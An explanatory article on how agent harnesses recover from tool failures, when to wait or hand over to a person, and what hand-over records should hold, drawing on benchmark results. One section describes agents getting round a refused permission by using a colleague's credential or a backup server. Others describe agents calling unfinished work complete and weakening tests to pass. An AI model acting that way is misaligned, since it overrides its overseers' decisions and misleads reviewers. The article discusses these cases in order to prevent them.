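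The test also draws new faults for every recovery attempt, which favours retrying because a fault can vanish just because the harness tried again. Retry alone solved 73% of runs with outdated information and 86% of those with contradictory evidence, but only 63% of those with timeouts. In practice one would expect the reverse, since querying the same source again rarely returns newer information. If faults had persisted across attempts, retrying would probably have done worse and self-healing's lead would have been larger.

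A smaller problem with the comparison is that different methods can face different faults. Suresh Babu and Agrawal describe the fault schedules as matched, but the random seed includes the method's name. This may explain why the full system scored higher in the removal experiment (99.3%) than in the main one (98.8%), even though the main one included easy runs without faults. Differences of less than a percentage point are therefore best ignored, but the four-point lead over retrying is too large to explain this way.

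Chen, Gu and colleagues built a test with the opposite bias, in which Claude models carried out a chain of calculations containing planted faults. The agents always recovered from a broken tool, because they could do the calculation themselves. They almost never recovered when the context held a corrupted value or when two earlier results conflicted, and retrying only delayed the discovery of the problem. But the planted fault stayed in the prompt at every retry, so a plain retry was unlikely to work.

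To test silent failures, the self-healing study replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones. Methods without a verifier returned a wrong answer in 13% to 18% of runs, and self-healing without its verifier had the highest rate. With the verifier, it returned no wrong answers. That verifier used the tasks' own success criteria, so the result shows how much a perfect verifier would help.

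In a small version of the test, with 30 runs per method, a live model chose the tools and wrote the answers. Retrying, replanning and self-healing all solved every task. In a separate comparison, one fewer of the 30 runs succeeded when the verifier was removed. The advantage of diagnosis has therefore appeared only with simulated agents.

### Deciding in advance which response is right

Random faults make recovery hard to grade. An agent that retries blindly looks robust if the fault happens to vanish, and an agent that sensibly switches tools may get no credit if another fault follows. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by deciding the right response before each run starts. In some runs, the original route stays open and a retry can work. In others, they block one tool throughout, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In a third group, used only for training,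 they block every route, so the agent should stop.

Open tools also fail at random. Each call has a 40% chance of a fault, but the same tool never has more than two random faults in a row. A harness that switched tools after three failed tries would therefore never abandon an open tool because of an error message or stay with a blocked one, and it wouldn't need to diagnose anything. Real outages come with no such guarantee, but the example shows how well a short fixed order can work when someone knows how long random faults last.

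The seven open models in the test had no such rule. Across ten sets of tasks, scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set when tools could fail, by up to 46.7 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the stronger models, fell from 91% to 71% on telecom support.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues then gave the agent written guidance: a list of substitute tools, rules for when to retry, check or escalate, and figures on how often runs had recovered from each error with each tool. With this guidance, a model with four billion parameters solved 36.9% of unseen retail tasks under faults, up from 20.1%. A model twice that size gained only six percentage points, so a leading model might gain little.

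Guidance on what to do after each error helped this model far more than the odds of recovery did. On the full set of tasks, the list and the rules alone raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, the recovery figures alone raised it to 24.9%, and both together raised it to 37.8%.

The benefit also depended on how clearly the error showed.

| Planted error | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance |
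|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Authentication error | 13.5% | 25.9% |
| Outdated value, no error message | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Wrong fact, no error message | 33.8% | 29.2% |

The drop in the last row may be due to chance. The overall pattern fits the self-healing results, because guidance on choosing a response can help only once the agent has noticed a failure.

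### Fixed rules against a model's repair

When a harness decides to repair a step, it must also choose who writes the repair. *CAX-Agent* compares two options for scripts that run engineering simulations, such as a beam bending or a plate heating up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scripts for 50 simple tasks, and the paper tested each of three strategies three times on every task.

With fixed rules, the harness searched the solver's error log for four known problems and edited the script accordingly. For instance, if the program had failed to divide the shape into small elements, the harness doubled their size. In the model-written strategy, Claude read the log and rewrote the script.

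| Strategy | Script runs allowed | Tasks completed | Average human score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1 | 69.3% | 2.74 |
| Fixed rules | 2 | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Model-written repair | 4 | 92.7% | 3.59 |

The model had up to three attempts to repair a script and the rules had one, so the comparison does not separate the quality of the repairs from their number. If about 31% of first scripts fail under every strategy, the rules fixed 26% of the failures in one attempt and the model fixed 76% in up to three. The model would reach 76% if each repair had a 38% chance of working. If the rules had also had three attempts and fixed 26% of the remaining failures each time, they would have completed about 88% of tasks. They would probably have done worse than that, because a rule that has failed once will usually make the same edit again. Still, the number of attempts may account for a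 good part of the gap between the model and the rules.

A task counted as completed if the run produced at least one image, which is weak evidence that the simulation was right. On the human scores, which are more informative, model-written repair did clearly better than the rules, but the difference between the rules and no recovery could have been chance. Some of the rules may help the solver produce an image but make the result less accurate, since larger elements usually reduce a simulation's accuracy.

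CAX-Agent is designed to escalate from rules to the model, then to the model with more context, and finally to a person. The experiment tested the rules and the model only separately, so it cannot show whether trying the rules first is a good idea. One advantage of starting with rules is that a text edit takes almost no computation, while a model's script takes 10,000 tokens or more. But each failed edit also uses up a solver run, which could take hours on a large simulation.

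### A separate ladder for each kind of failure

*RegenHarness*, the robot harness with a budget for each recovery action, combines the two designs. The harness first puts the failure into a class, and each class has its own ordered list of measures:

- If the robot cannot find its target, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint.
- If it makes no progress, it plans a new local route and then switches to a different skill.
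- If an action is unsafe, it stops and then hands over to a person.

None of these lists has to start with a retry, which would be a very bad first step for an unsafe action. Within each list, the harness still moves from milder to more drastic measures. A wrong diagnosis can still put the harness on the wrong list, but it does less damage than it would if the harness had only one action per class.

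The design also lets the harness block a failed action from being repeated unless there is new evidence. For the expired credential, this would block the second request until someone renewed the credential. Gumaan similarly concluded from experiments on copying that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it. If a server is busy, however, a literal version of the rule would block the correct response, which is to wait and retry, because only the time has changed. An overnight runner would have to count a completed wait as new evidence, or first send a small request to see whether the server answers.

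No published result isolates the effect of these ladders. The paper plans an experiment that would remove only bounded recovery, but it reports no outcome. It describes a four-legged robot that inspected a warehouse on a spoken command and reported boxes blocking a passage. On the way back, the robot rejected some paths because of possible collisions and found another. Its ordinary navigation software did this, so the episode did not use the recovery ladder.

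### Can agents find another route?

Choosing to replan helps only if the agent can find a plan that works. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. When the agent called a function from one solution, the harness could disable that function and return a message saying it was unavailable and the agent should try a different one.

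In these tests of models that are now old, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. The open model Qwen 2.5 lost only a little accuracy when the prompt contained just the three functions it needed. The agents therefore struggled mainly to find the alternative among thousands of functions, even though the error message included an instruction to look for one.

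*When Tools Fail*, the benchmark that separates transient from permanent faults and visible from silent ones, includes results for models from early 2026. In three quarters of its 400 tasks, another tool or sequence of tools can replace the broken one. In the rest, a permanent fault makes the task impossible to complete, and the agent succeeds by ending it properly. The table shows the share of tasks solved, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that prepared the model for tool failures.

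| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary prompt | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Transient, with error message | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Permanent, with error message | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Transient, silent | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Permanent, silent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

With the warning, Claude handled visible transient faults almost as if they had not happened, but permanent faults still made it fail nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise solve. These models can evidently retry when told to, but still have difficulty finding another route. On the benchmark, recovery also improved with model size much more slowly than ordinary task performance, so it would be unwise to assume without testing that the stronger models of late 2026 have closed the gap.

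According to *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents on long tasks often make some progress, then leave every workable path and fail to return, even when their searches have already found a tool that would help. Missing information therefore does not always explain why they fail.

This evidence supports keeping replanning late in the order, since replanning often fails even when a solution exists. It also suggests adding a level just before replanning that uses less compute. If the team knows that two tools do the same job, the harness can store the pair and switch automatically, so the model does not have to rediscover the alternative during a failure.

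### Which failures favour which design

No experiment has compared two harnesses that have the same recovery measures when only one can skip escalation levels. The following recommendations therefore rest on the cost argument and the partial evidence above.

| Failure | Best start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, or of unknown cause | Retry, then climb in order | The retry is cheap compared with a wrong diagnosis |
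| Malformed call | Repair | The same call will fail again, and the message usually names the fault |
| Expired credential | Repair if the harness may renew it, otherwise hand-over | The signal is clear and a retry has almost no chance |
| Permanently missing tool | A stored substitute, then a new plan | Models often fail to find the alternative themselves |
| Wrong plan | New plan | Milder measures can hide the fault |
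| Wrong output without an error | Verification | Neither design can start without a signal |
| Payment or message with an unknown outcome | A check of the outcome | A retry might repeat the action |

A wrong plan is the clearest case against a fixed order. In the invoice run, a compulsory repair could lead the agent to weaken the tests, which would do more damage than a new plan. A wrong plan can be hard to recognise, and one failed test is weak evidence of it. But if three different edits to the printing module leave the same totals wrong, that is good reason for the harness to skip further repairs.

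A sensible default is to start at the lowest escalation level and start higher only when specific evidence supports it, such as an error code that identifies the cause or a record that the same fault has persisted through several attempts. Each failed retry makes a transient cause less likely. A model's unsupported opinion that the server is probably gone is not enough reason to start higher.

The harness also has to check whether its diagnosis was right. In *Sentry* (2026), a system that learns from earlier recoveries, a verifier receives the original diagnosis and judges whether the intervention fixed that failure, not whether the task is going well overall. If the code library accepts the new credential and the next test fails, the harness should record the repair as a success and treat the failed test as a new problem. Without that distinction, it might renew the valid credential again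 or abandon a repair that had worked.

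## When to stop, wait or hand over to a person

A run can end in four ways, and the reviewer or next agent that receives the result needs to know which one happened.

| Ending | When it applies | What it must leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A check outside the agent accepts the result | The result and the evidence from the check |
| Reduced result | The agent finished only part of the task, or used a weaker method | The result, with a label that states what is missing |
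| Hand-over | A person can supply something the harness cannot | The saved work and a record with a specific request |
| Termination | The run reaches a limit, or nobody can usefully help | The saved work, the reason for stopping, and any actions whose outcome is unknown |

Success needs an outside check because agents often treat wrong work as finished. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents report a request as done once their own tests pass, even if those tests miss a mistake, and that the next request then fails about twice as often. When agents learned from an outside check that their work was wrong and had one round to repair it, completion rose from 51% to 59%. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 198 workspaces that agents submitted as complete although hidden tests still failed. The benchmark gives these workspaces to a second agent without warning it that anything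 is wrong.

A reduced result looks like a success unless the agent labels it as reduced. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* lists silently lowering quality among common mistakes and recommends notifying users. Suppose the overnight agent that cannot download "billing-core" edits the code anyway and runs only the tests that do not need the package. The proposed change is useful to a reviewer if the agent attaches the note "12 of 40 tests not run", but without that note the reviewer may merge the change without knowing that tests were skipped.

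A run stopped by a limit also needs its own label. Docker's agent software ends a run that exceeds its budget with the reason `budget_exceeded`, so monitoring tools can distinguish it from a completed run. The message also includes the setting that stopped the run, and there is no option to continue. In the documented example, the agent had spent $0.0312 on a budget of $0.0300, so the software evidently checked the budget after the money was spent.

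### How often agents recover by themselves

Handing over too early wastes a person's time if the agent was about to fix the problem. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

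| Model | Tasks | Errors | Resolved by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web only | 201 | 32.8% |

The first three models worked on the same set of tasks. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still resolved about 20 percentage points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The GPT-5 figure is not comparable because its tasks and harness were different and its records contained no screenshots to confirm a recovery. All four are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

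Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the Web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. The three models on the shared tasks had the same median and recovered about equally fast, but they differed in how often they recovered.

Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised its mistake. A harness that waits for the model to write "I made an error" would therefore miss many recoveries in progress.

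Agents that resolved an error did not always complete the task. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every error, 18.0% when they resolved only some, and 20.6% when they resolved none.

#### Does one recovery help with the next?

Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from an error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that an agent can reuse a fix that worked.

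This is only a correlation, and the same pattern would appear even if agents learned nothing. Suppose two types of error are equally common, and agents always resolve 90% of one type and 20% of the other. If an agent has just resolved an error, there is an 82% chance that it was the easy type. The agent will therefore resolve a second error of the same type 77% of the time, but one of the other type only 33% of the time.

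To measure learning, researchers would have to compare equally difficult errors with and without an earlier recovery. A harness can still use the correlation to make forecasts, whether the agent learned something or the error was easy.

### Predicting which errors need help

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, a predictor that uses the task and up to five recent steps to estimate, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Classifiers trained on earlier cases use the text, the screenshots or both, while a language model estimates how hard the error will be for this agent. A formula then weights each classifier according to that estimate and which model runs the agent.

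They scored it by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to resolved and unresolved errors.

| Model that runs the agent | Best other method | ReCoF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% |

The average relative gain is 9%, but most of it comes from Kimi. The reported percentages imply that the Kimi test contained just 55 errors, of which 18 stayed unresolved. ReCoF identified 10 to 11 of those 18 on average, compared with 8 for the best other method, and raised fewer false alarms.

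In the test, ReCoF missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that needed help, and nearly 30% of its calls for help were unnecessary. A real harness would probably do worse because it has to notice the error first, while the test starts from errors that reviewers had identified after reading the whole record. Duan and colleagues also did not intervene in any run, so they could not show that acting on ReCoF's predictions leads to more finished tasks.

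### Advice in the middle of a run

A harness can also give the agent advice before it involves a person. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe such a system at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside their editor. It works as follows:

1. At fixed intervals, the harness sends the record of the run to an observer, which is a second model. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
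2. The observer looks for departures from the user's instructions, loops, and tool calls that keep failing.
3. If it finds a problem, it writes short guidance, such as telling the agent to reuse a file it has already read.
4. The harness adds the guidance to the agent's context after the next action. The user does not see it.

Model-based classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 sessions, and loops in 5%. Loops were more frequent with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), so using the more capable model did not eliminate them.

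Agents recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one intervention and 79.1% of sessions with several, as judged by a model that read the 15 steps after the guidance. In a manual check of a few dozen sessions, about 86% of the model's "recovered" verdicts were correct. The more important limitation is that these figures have no comparison group. Many of the agents would have recovered anyway, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem.

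Two comparisons give a better idea of the guidance's effect. In the first, the observer checked some sessions without giving advice. It found problems in 18.6% of checks in those sessions and 15.1% of checks in sessions where it gave advice, a reduction of about a fifth. The statistical test treated every check as independent, although each session contributed about five, so the result is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

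The second was a 15-day experiment that split all users' traffic in half. With Wink, the tool call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, token use per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These effects are small partly because most sessions had no problem to correct. They are still the strongest evidence here that advice during a run helps in ordinary use, but the experiment did not measure whether the finished code was correct.

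Agents failed to recover most often because they ignored the guidance (37%) or ended the task too early (22%). Guidance about departing from instructions could also make the agent stop and ask the user a question. This is a minor nuisance when the user is working in an editor, but an overnight run would sit idle until morning.

### A simple rule for waiting

Whether an agent should wait or hand over to a person depends on the loss from a hand-over (*h*, mostly the person's time), the extra loss if the agent waits and doesn't recover (*w*), and the chance that it recovers by itself (*p*).

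An immediate hand-over costs *h*. If the harness waits and the agent recovers, the rule counts no cost. If the agent does not recover, the harness has lost *w* and still has to hand over. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

(1 − *p*)(*w* + *h*)

This is less than *h* when

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *h*)

With *h* = 10 and *w* = 5, the threshold recovery rate is 5/15, or one third. At the 54.8% average recovery rate on the desktop and browser tasks, the average loss is 6.8 from waiting and 10 from handing over, so the harness should wait. At the 32.8% rate on the Web tasks, the average loss from waiting rises to 10.1, so handing over is slightly better.

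The harness should repeat the calculation as the run continues, because *p* falls when an error persists. Suppose an agent resolves 40 of 100 errors within four steps and another 15 later. At the start, *p* is 55%. After four steps, 60 errors remain and the agent will resolve only 15 of them, so *p* is 25% and the harness should hand over.

The rule leaves out several things that can change the answer:

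- **The cost of a successful wait.** The agent uses tokens whether or not it recovers. If the harness loses *w* in both cases, the threshold rises to *w*/*h*, which is 50% in the example.
- **Irreversible harm.** If there is a 2% chance that the agent does damage worth 500 while the harness waits, the expected harm is 10, as much as the hand-over itself. No value of *p* then makes waiting cheaper. The harness can reduce this risk by blocking writes and messages while the agent tries to recover.
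- **Limited human attention.** A person who receives one request may answer it carefully, but the thirtieth of the morning may get a glance. The value of *h* therefore rises with the number of hand-overs. At two in the morning, an early hand-over may also gain nothing, because nobody will read it before eight.

The harness can estimate *p* from its records of similar errors. The agent should not supply the estimate, because Ramp Labs, the research group of a spend-management company, found that models able to write code were poor judges of whether their work justified spending more.

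### Work left at the limit

A run that reaches its limit may have finished the task without submitting it. Suppose two models each attempt 100 coding tasks under a tight step limit. Counting only submitted answers, the first solves 35 tasks and the second solves 5. Counting the files left in the workspace at the limit, the first solves 40 and the second solves 60. The second model is better at coding but rarely submits in time. A harness that deletes the workspace when there is no submission would discard the second model's correct solutions to 55 tasks.

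An agent can have a correct solution well before it submits it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points, and at 61 of those points the code already passed the official tests.

Benchmarks differ in how they score runs that reach a limit. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts every run that exceeds 250 steps as unresolved, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) grades whatever change exists after 50 minutes. When the limit is tight, a low score may partly reflect a failure to submit.

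An agent that writes reports may leave much less to save than a coding agent, whose edits are already in its files. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test in which agents combine the findings of medical studies, 43 of 160 runs reached a 40-message cap with no answer. One model submitted 39 answers out of 40 and another only 20, although the quality of the submitted answers was similar across the four models. A report-writing agent has to save a draft during the run so that people can use its findings later.

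Raising the step limit can produce more submissions without making them better. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), in which agents write checks for software, found that two open models submitted work on 68% and 77% of tasks with 30 steps, and on 95% with 50. The work submitted within 50 steps was no more likely to be right.

#### Closing a run properly

The harness can instruct the agent to finish while some budget remains. In *OPAL* (2026), where coding agents improve libraries of formal proofs, the harness sends one warning at 80% of the turn limit, with an instruction to leave the code in a state that compiles. *Par for the Proof* (2026), on a similar task, bases the warning on spending. When the money spent plus 2.5 times the cost of the most expensive turn reaches $3, the harness instructs the agent to test once more and submit. If the most expensive turn cost 20 cents, the warning comes at $2.50.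 In an earlier version, the agent reasoned about its own budget and stopped after spending only $1.00 to $1.40.

When the agent reaches a limit, the harness should stop new actions, find out what happened to any unfinished ones, save the workspace and run the tests on the saved copy. The tests need no model calls, so they can run even if the token budget is used up. The harness should also keep the last version that passed the most tests, because the limit may interrupt the agent halfway through an edit.

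*Do Not Restart* (2026) deals with what a successor must do with the saved state, and *Everything Is a Commit* (Sang, 2026) shows how to store it. Sang's harness saves every turn and every version of the files in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Saving added a median of only 0.55% to the running time. Because the conversation and the files are in one store, a person can return both to the same moment.

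Restoring the work is less reliable. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent software. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a saved checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports. These counts are not failure rates, because people are more likely to write about a failed recovery than a smooth one. Still, they give teams a good reason to practise restoring a run before they need to.

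### Why a refused permission ends the attempt

The team wants the agent to overcome most errors, but a refused permission may reflect a decision about what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent finds another way to the same result, it has overridden that decision.

Recovery measures make an agent more likely to work around a restriction. If the code library refuses the download of "billing-core", an agent told to repair the step might search the disk, find a colleague's credential and use it. An agent told to replan might copy the package from a backup server. Either way, the step would succeed and the harness would record a recovery. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

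When an agent is refused permission for an action, the harness should stop the attempt and block other routes to the same effect. The refusal has to apply to the whole run. Otherwise, the agent could try again under a new plan or through a child agent. The agent may continue with work that does not need that permission. The harness may also renew an expired credential if the team authorised this beforehand, because the renewal then uses a permission the harness already has.

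The waiting rule does not apply to refusals, because a high value of *p* would mean that the agent is likely to get past a restriction the team needs to enforce. The harness may not recognise every refusal, since a service may report one as "not found". The agent's account should therefore have no access to other people's credentials or to the backup server.

### What a hand-over record should contain

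KC and Budathoki measured how much a record helps when a second agent takes over. At each of the 181 interruptions, the second agent received the same files, either alone or with one of three kinds of record: the full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings. The table shows the results when Qwen3.6-27B served as both agents.

| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median actions and tool results | Median tokens read |
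|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Files and full log | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

Two other successor models also needed far fewer steps and tokens when they had a record. The effect on the number of tasks solved was less consistent, and notes and summaries clearly increased it, in statistical terms, for only one of the three models. Records saved the most work when the first agent had already seen a test fail and changed the code in response, because the files do not show what it had tested or why it made the change.

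A record can also mislead. One model solved slightly fewer unfinished tasks with notes than without, and KC and Budathoki warn that a successor may trust its predecessor's interpretation too much. They presented every record as historical evidence for the successor to verify. The successors they tested were fairly small models, so the figures do not show how much time a person would save.

A person also needs to know what decision to make, so the request should come first. For the overnight run without "billing-core", a useful record might look like this:

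| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Renew the agent's credential for the code library, or close the issue |
| Reason for stopping | At 00:04 the library refused the download: "credential expired at 00:00". The harness may not renew it |
| Finished and checked | Edits to two files; 28 of 40 tests pass |
| Not checked | The other 12 tests, which need billing-core |
| Effects outside the workspace | None: no messages sent and no change proposed |
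| Already tried | One download; no other route |
| Uncertain | The edit assumes that billing-core rounds to the nearest cent |
| How to resume | The name of the saved copy, the command for the 12 tests, and $3.20 of the $5 budget |
| Deadline | 10:00; the run then ends and the saved copy remains |

The entry on outside effects is essential when the agent has already acted. *Do Not Restart* requires a successor to continue from the state the first agent reached, respect its accepted choices and completed effects, and meet every remaining obligation before claiming success. If the first agent has paid a supplier but not filed the receipt, the successor only has to file the receipt, and starting again could pay the supplier twice.

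The harness should fill in most fields from its own log, including the exact error, the test results and the spending. It should collect the rest while the agent works, because an agent that has reached its limit cannot write notes. In *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026), the agent regularly records its current hypothesis, findings, decisions and unfinished work. The full system also reminds the agent of these notes and searches for code that a change may affect. With it, completion on one set of coding tasks rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. On another set, the agent fixed more bugs but also broke more tests that had previously passed.

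If several runs need the same credential, the harness should combine their requests into one that lists the affected issues. A person would take longer to read thirty separate messages and might miss one about a different problem.

### If nobody answers

The agent should not run while it waits for a person. The harness saves the state, stops the model and frees any shared resources, such as a locked database, so that waiting uses almost nothing and work on other issues can continue. The harness can send a reminder or contact a second person before the deadline.

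When the deadline passes, the harness ends the run, much as Wei's design cancels a step after a wait for approval times out. The harness must never treat the lack of a reply as approval. In the example, the issue returns to the queue marked "waiting for credential", and the task runner must not start it again until someone renews the credential. Otherwise the next night's run would be refused for the same reason and send the same request.

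An answer may also arrive after the deadline. If someone renews the credential on Monday, the harness can start from the saved copy with the remaining budget, but it must first check whether colleagues changed the same files over the weekend. An approval for a particular action needs a similar check. Permission to send a customer a corrected invoice on Friday may no longer be valid on Monday if a colleague has since sent one.
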